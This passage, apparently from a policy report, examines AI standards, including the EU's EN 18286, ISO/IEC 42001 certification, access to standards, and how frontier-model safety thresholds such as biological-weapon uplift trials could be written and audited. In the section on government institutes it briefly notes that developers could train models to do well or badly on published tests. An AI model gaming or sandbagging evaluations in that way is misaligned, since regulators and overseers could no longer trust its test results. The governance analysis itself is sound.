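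The age-bias test remains a problem because its 84% result passed only against the company's own 80% limit. Meeting that limit doesn't guarantee compliance with EU equality law, which may require an objective justification for a practice that puts older applicants at a particular disadvantage. EN 18286 requires a process for dealing with this risk but doesn't set a better limit, and it leaves the detailed requirements for data, accuracy and human oversight to other standards.

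Where no cited standard exists, the draft allows a provider to use common specifications, other standards or its own technical solution. Other standards and the provider's own solution bring no presumption of conformity. The company could therefore follow EN 18286 fully and still have to prove that its ranking model meets Articles 9 to 15.

Nobody outside the company has to check any of this before the product goes on sale. The Act lets providers of hiring software assess their own conformity, and requires outside assessment mainly for certain biometric systems and for products that already need it under other EU laws. The company may therefore complete the EU procedure, which has legal effect, without an independent auditor, even though one was involved in its ISO certification, which has no legal effect.

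The 2026 amendments let all small and medium-sized firms meet the quality system duty in a simplified way, an option previously limited to microenterprises.

### Late standards and a postponed law

JTC 21 approved the EN 18286 project in October 2024, more than a year after the Commission's first request. By the following autumn, several related drafts were so late that the boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, at their meeting on 14–16 October 2025 the boards asked for a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 to finish six of the most delayed texts. They also allowed publication without a formal vote after a positive enquiry, in which case comments from the enquiry could be addressed only in the next version.

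The enquiry on EN 18286 ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. The boards' decision would have allowed CEN and CENELEC to skip the final vote, but a catalogue entry records "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" on 11 June, so they may have held the vote anyway. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

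CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates the standard's effect in claiming that it "changes everything", because its companion standards are unfinished. The logging standard and CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, were still drafts in July 2026, and CEN's catalogue listed EN 18228 as under development mid-year.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, legislators adopted the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The recitals cite late standards as one reason for the delay, along with missing guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities.

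A late voluntary standard had therefore helped to delay a binding law. Companies could in principle have complied without any standards, since the Act itself sets out the requirements. But legislators accepted that this would cost too much and that authorities might interpret the rules differently. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if EN 18228 and the other standards are late again.

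### Duplicated work

To a company that sells worldwide, a separate European standard looks like the repetition that the G7 wanted to reduce. CEN responds that a provider doesn't need to maintain a second quality system, because it can add the European requirements to its existing one, whether that follows ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 9001 or the medical device standard ISO 13485.

This answer is mostly convincing. If the Commission had cited ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, the hiring company would have saved some reformatting, but the Act would still have required the incident reports and the assessment of harm to applicants. The citation could have made those requirements easier to overlook. The stronger complaint is that SC 42 and JTC 21 can now revise their standards on different schedules and in different directions.

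In the Digital Omnibus, EU legislators call on the Commission to request standards that combine the requirements of the AI Act and older product laws, so that a maker of medical AI could avoid repeating tests and paperwork. No comparable arrangement covers the laws of Korea or Colorado.

EN 18286 will nevertheless be adopted in some countries outside the EU, because CEN's members must adopt every European standard unchanged as a national standard, and they include the British, Swiss and Turkish standards bodies. A company in London can therefore use the same text as one in Paris, but following it gives no presumption of conformity under British law.

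### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the experts' employers to be made public and consultants to disclose their clients. The Commission replied that standardisation is a private, market-driven activity and that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It did require CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they were helping small firms and civil society take part.

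CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, which is some evidence of wider participation. But consumer groups can comment without having a vote of their own, and large companies can more easily send an expert to years of meetings. Outsiders can neither confirm nor dismiss the charge of industry dominance because there is no public list of affiliations. The small drafting group created in October 2025 made the charge even harder to assess, since fewer people were writing the most delayed texts.

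The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also suggested ways for it to press for more openness. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made the request public two days later. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission had earlier cited data protection and copyright as reasons for keeping JTC 21's minutes private. Data protection may justify removing some names, but it is a weak reason to withhold the arguments behind a text with legal effect.

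### Who can read them

Standards bodies sell their documents, including EN 18286. The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose four such standards to two non-profit groups. Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money?*, calls the decision a landmark. Fortuna (2024), in *Court ruling casts doubt on blocs standards bodies funding*, reported that the ruling could threaten a lucrative business for private standards bodies.

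The court did not abolish copyright in harmonized standards, as CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024) stressed. A right to request a document from the Commission is also less useful to a small software firm than a free download.

The Commission applied the ruling to international standards owned by ISO and IEC, deciding on 27 September 2024 to grant access to them. *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) records that ISO and IEC asked the EU's General Court on 6 December to annul that decision. They argue that the Commission should have consulted them and considered the public interest in international standards separately from that in harmonised ones.

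A later judgment has weakened their position more generally. In that case, a Dutch anti-smoking foundation wanted cigarettes tested against emission limits in an EU directive that relied on ISO measuring methods. According to IBF Solutions, the Court of Justice ruled on 21 April 2026 that people must have free access to international standards to which a directive refers. Clarke-Williams (2026) reports in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* that the EU would be responsible for the costs.

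These cases affect interoperability as well as transparency. If EU law relies on an ISO text, ISO may lose sales of that text unless someone compensates it. ISO therefore has a reason to be cautious about the Vienna route, and Europe has another reason to write its own standards, even where the technical content could be shared.

The Commission's fallback, common specifications, raises a related copyright problem. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, warns that copyright questions must be resolved before such specifications can be both accessible and internationally compatible. If the Commission cannot reproduce an ISO text, it may have to write different requirements for the same task.

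The Commission planned to propose a new Standardisation Regulation at the end of September 2026, as part of a package called the European Product Act, according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*. The stated aim is to make the standardisation system faster, more inclusive and more flexible. CEN-CENELEC's *European Product Act* supports revising the regulation together with the EU's general rules on products and market surveillance. Kommerskollegium is more worried about timing, because a separate proposal would extend common specifications to more laws before the reform is complete. Companies could then face more Europe-only rules while the problem of using international texts remained unsolved.

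## Whether standards can carry safety requirements for the most capable models

JTC 21 could write EN 18286 because the AI Act already listed the high-risk uses and the duties of companies that supply systems for them. Governments have settled much less about the most capable general-purpose models. A frontier safety requirement addresses severe risks from those models. For example, it might require a company to test for dangerous capabilities or hold back a model above a set threshold.

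According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 mainly address narrow AI systems. The general risk process can probably be applied more widely. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) adapts ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST framework for developers of general-purpose models. But a frontier safety requirement also has to limit what a developer may decide, and a risk process only covers how the developer reaches a decision.

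### The parts of a frontier safety requirement

A safety requirement for the most capable models has five parts. A standard can carry a part only if people agree on its terms, can repeat its measurements and can find an auditor who can check it.

| Part | Agreed terms | Repeatable measurement | Auditor able to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Mostly | Not needed | Yes, from documents and interviews |
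| Which capabilities to test | For the main risk areas | Partly; results vary with the tools and effort of the testers | Few, and they need access to the model |
| What result is too dangerous | No | No | Only against the developer's own threshold |
| Which safeguards follow | Partly | Weak evidence on how well they work | Yes for their presence, less so for their strength |
| When to stop | No; "release" may or may not include use inside the company | Yes, once a threshold exists | Yes, with access to internal records |

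Developers already test for similar dangers, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but they differ more in how they find new ones. ISO's risk guidelines call for systematic identification, but *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) found that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions without describing any systematic method.

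Companies also attach different consequences to reaching a threshold. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Meta's thresholds in the 2025 frameworks led to "do not release" or "stop development", while Anthropic's and OpenAI's triggered stronger safeguards. Both approaches would meet a standard that required only some action at the threshold, so compliance would give a regulator little information about what a company would do.

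### Writing the biological-weapon rule as a clause

Take the rule "do not release a model that gives a novice material help towards a biological weapon". Most people would accept it as it stands, but an auditor could not apply it. A first attempt at a clause might read:

> The developer shall not release a model if novices with access to it complete the reference tasks at a rate more than T percentage points above that of novices without access.

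A committee could probably agree on who counts as a novice. In 2025 OpenAI's Preparedness Framework referred to people with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave an undergraduate science degree as an example. Agreeing on the reference tasks is harder, because testers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon. They use substitutes such as written plans or harmless laboratory work, and experts can disagree about how well success at these predicts success at building a weapon.

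The clause also needs a rule for uncertainty. Suppose T is 15 points and a trial has 50 novices in each group. Four succeed without the model (8%) and nine succeed with it (18%), a difference of 10 points, so the model passes. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 23 points. If the clause applied T to the upper end of the interval, the model could not be released. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 6 to 14 points and the model would pass under either rule, but few developers would want to recruit a thousand novices before every release.

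The comparison group is also unclear, because "without access" could mean with no AI at all, with the developer's previous model or with a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using several such baselines, and warn that a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in risk. If each model adds 8 points over its predecessor, every release stays under a 15-point limit, but after three releases novices do 24 points better than when the series began.

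A better clause would therefore specify the kind of details that standards committees ordinarily settle: the baseline, the minimum size of the trial, how to treat uncertainty, whether testers leave the model's safeguards on, and whether "release" includes giving the model to the company's own staff.

The number T expresses how much danger the public should accept. In aviation, US guidance says that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear guidance treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues, who cite both figures, point out that the US aviation regulator, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. These figures describe harm directly, whereas a score on a substitute task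 describes a capability, and nobody has a reliable way to convert between the two.

Under ISO/IEC 42001 the developer would choose T, just as the hiring company chose its 80% limit. The developer would have to document the assessment and have a manager accept the remaining risk. But one developer could set T at 5 and another at 25, and both could pass the audit.

Deciding what a test result means for a model's release still takes considerable judgement. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which people who used its Claude Opus 4 model to draft plans to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold, so it released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution. Another developer could have treated the same result as a pass, or as a reason not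 to release the model at all.

### Measuring general capability

A standard could try to avoid such trials by setting its limits on general capability instead, but it would still need an agreed measure. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on measures of frontier risk, and some of it reports evaluation scores with little explanation of where they come from. They mention one recent proposal, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long those tasks take a human. The result depends on which tasks the testers choose.

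Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would be easier to repeat, because two laboratories with the same model and text should get the same score. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower scores mean better predictions.

However, a developer could train the model on text that resembles the test, lowering the score without making the model more capable. Later training can also give a model new abilities without improving its text prediction.

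Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how much they help a novice, depending on their later training and the tools attached to them. A developer might use perplexity to decide when to run the expensive trial, but it could not replace the trial.

### What Anthropic's certificate establishes

Anthropic announced on 13 January 2025 that it had become one of the first frontier developers to obtain accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Schellman Compliance, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued the certificate. Anthropic (2025) called it independent validation that the company had a comprehensive framework to "identify, assess and mitigate potential risks".

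The certificate's relevance to severe risks depends on its scope, which the announcement does not give. Anthropic lists the certificate on a support page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, and refers users of its consumer products to a different page. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the scope is built around what businesses buy. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) doesn't name a scope, model or category of risk either.

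Other companies publish more. ServiceNow, a business software company, states that its certificate covers only the management system supporting its AI products. It also gives its role as "AI producer and AI provider" and cites the dated statement of applicability on which the certificate is based. A customer can at least tell from this which activities the auditors were supposed to examine. Anthropic directs readers to its Trust Center for its certificate.

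Whatever its scope, the certificate shows that an accredited body judged Anthropic's management system to meet ISO/IEC 42001. It doesn't show that a particular model is safe, that Anthropic's threshold for biological risk is low enough or that its safeguards would withstand a determined attacker. The announcement says the certification "builds on" existing work, including the Responsible Scaling Policy, but not that the auditors assessed the thresholds in that policy. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes its certifications as independent validation of "our risk frameworks", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean more than the certificate shows.

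Before ISO/IEC 42001 existed, Peter Cihon, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) that market pressure would spread standards for products but would be too weak to spread standards for fundamental research and other practices far removed from a sale. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate fits that prediction. Business customers ask for ISO certificates in their tenders, but they have much less reason to ask how a laboratory handles a dangerous model before anyone can buy it.

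### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, with the same presumption of conformity. But the European Commission describes the standards now in preparation as covering only high-risk systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the draft of EN 18286 was designed for the duties of general-purpose model providers, which include adversarial testing and assessing systemic risk.

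The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice serves in place of a standard for now. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the EU AI Act's category for the most capable models. Signing is voluntary. Providers can use the code to help show compliance, but it does not give them the presumption of conformity that a cited harmonised standard would.

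Measure 8.1 of the code would translate readily into a standard. It requires providers to allocate four responsibilities and describe the allocation in their safety frameworks:

- **Risk oversight** means supervising how the company manages systemic risk.
- **Risk ownership** means managing a particular risk, such as biological misuse.
- **Support and monitoring** means helping the owners and checking on their work.
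- **Risk assurance** means giving the company's supervisors an independent view of whether the arrangements are adequate.

A clause could require the company to name a person for each role and bar the person who owns a risk from providing assurance about it. An auditor could check this with an organisation chart and a few interviews, much as for the roles that ISO/IEC 42001 already requires. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides some of the material for such a clause. It interprets the Code's measure on allocating responsibility for risk, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist.

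The neighbouring measures are harder to audit. Measure 8.2 requires appropriate resources, including computing power, for the people with these responsibilities. An auditor can see how much a safety team received but may struggle to judge whether it was enough. Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture, which is even harder to verify.

The code is most flexible on how much risk is acceptable, which is also where the biological-weapon clause stalled. It requires providers to set criteria for accepting risk and to include a safety margin for testing errors and failed safeguards, but each provider chooses the level of risk it will accept. Providers may also express their risk estimates as a word such as "moderate", as a matrix, or as a range of probabilities and damages in euros, so two providers could both follow the code and produce estimates that nobody can compare.

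Measure 8.1 has the best chance of carrying over to other jurisdictions. A person responsible for biological risk under EU rules can also be responsible for it under California's, because the role does not depend on how much risk either one accepts.

### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The law does not specify which standards. According to HITRUST's *Understanding California's SB 53 Law for AI Governance and Compliance*, a large developer has annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

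A developer could mention ISO/IEC 42001 in its framework, but the law gives the certificate no particular weight. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could in effect say it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) argues that the law prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Both can be right, since a developer can still lower its standards but has to do so publicly.

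California legislators removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to an Assembly committee analysis. Another proposal, SB 813, would create a state commission to write two sets of standards for AI auditors, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for emerging best practice, according to a separate Assembly analysis.

SB 53 has produced some interoperability. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic says that it will use the framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The same framework may therefore serve several laws, as the G7 had hoped, but it is one company's document rather than an international standard, and another developer's framework could use different categories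 and thresholds.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

In December, the companies and the administration's AI task force made the accord more specific by setting deadlines for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as four central goals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

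This order is awkward because the companies will choose their auditors before they settle the minimum standards for the controls. An auditor hired in December might help shape the criteria it later applies, or might turn out to lack the skills those criteria require.

Audit firms have noticed the gap. Avani Desai, who runs the firm that certified Anthropic, wrote in *Schellman CEO* (2026) of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the auditors. The firm sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules could bring it business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by someone in the trade, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who charge less and do less work.

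ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 already contain rules on auditors' independence and competence. If the accord adopted these rules, a company could use auditors whose qualifications other countries recognise. But the rules cover audits of management systems. An auditor who satisfies them may not be able to judge whether a biology trial was well designed, and may not get to see its confidential details.

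The federal government also reviews frontier models under a separate voluntary framework, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. In a coalition letter of 9 September, ARI (2026) asked the President to publish the framework. While it stays confidential, foreign regulators cannot tell whether a model that passed the American review has met requirements similar to their own.

### Can standards bodies do this work?

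SC 42 reached agreement on ISO/IEC 42001 partly by letting each organisation set the difficult numbers itself. Frontier models also change faster than most things that standards cover. Fort (2024) notes in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that ISO typically revises standards every five years, although a committee can start a revision sooner. A capability test can become useless within months because models start to pass it routinely.

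Cihon (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, was more optimistic and called standards an "agile tool". In his main report, he suggests speeding them up by developing a text outside ISO and transferring it later. Another option is to put the slow-moving parts, such as responsibilities and trial design, in the standard and leave the current tests to a separate body. This division works less well in the EU, where the Commission cites a particular edition of a standard. A new test would carry no presumption of conformity until the Commission had reviewed and cited it, unless the standard effectively let someone else choose the test.

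The industry might set the thresholds itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has published guidance on thresholds, which Ziosi and colleagues cite among recent efforts to tie thresholds more closely to harm. Such guidance can be quick to produce and well informed. But SB 53 requires developers to explain how they use industry-consensus best practices, so companies may end up describing their compliance with practices they wrote together.

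In 2019 Cihon complained of the opposite problem, that leading laboratories were "conspicuously absent" from standards committees. Their absence would still be a mistake, because they know the most about testing their models. A sensible division of labor would have companies contribute heavily to test methods and a public authority set the acceptable level of risk, as in aviation.

Government safety institutes could supply some of the missing expertise. Fort recommends them as advisers to national delegations, which often lack deep technical knowledge of AI and so are vulnerable to industry capture. US Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell have introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which would give public bodies more of the work on AI standards, metrics and evaluation tools.

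Institutes could also keep the tests secret. A published set of biological-weapon tasks could teach attackers what to learn, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. A public standard could instead specify how to run the test and who may see it, while an institute holds the tasks. This would make interoperability harder, because a regulator in Seoul would have to trust a London institute's test without seeing its content. Close allies might accept that, but SC 42 also includes many countries that are not close allies.

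The United States and China both take part in ISO's work on AI, and each has reasons to distrust the other's proposals on advanced AI. The other members could outvote either country under ISO's voting rules, but a standard for frontier models that one of the two rejected would fail to cover many of the models it was meant for.

Fort proposes dividing the work among groups of different sizes. The eleven original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, which include the United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea, would work on safety thresholds and testing because they have similar values and can move quickly. The group could later submit its texts to SC 42. The United States and China would begin with something like incident response plans, and SC 42 would focus on subjects that benefit from wide participation, such as terminology.

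The G7's 2026 plan to compare risk assessment frameworks is a cautious step toward the first group. Even there, governments with shared values may not agree on T, because the EU leaves the level to providers and California asks only for disclosure. An agreement between the United States and China on incident response looks more attainable. American and Chinese developers could then report dangerous failures in the same format, even if their governments still disagreed about which models were safe to release.
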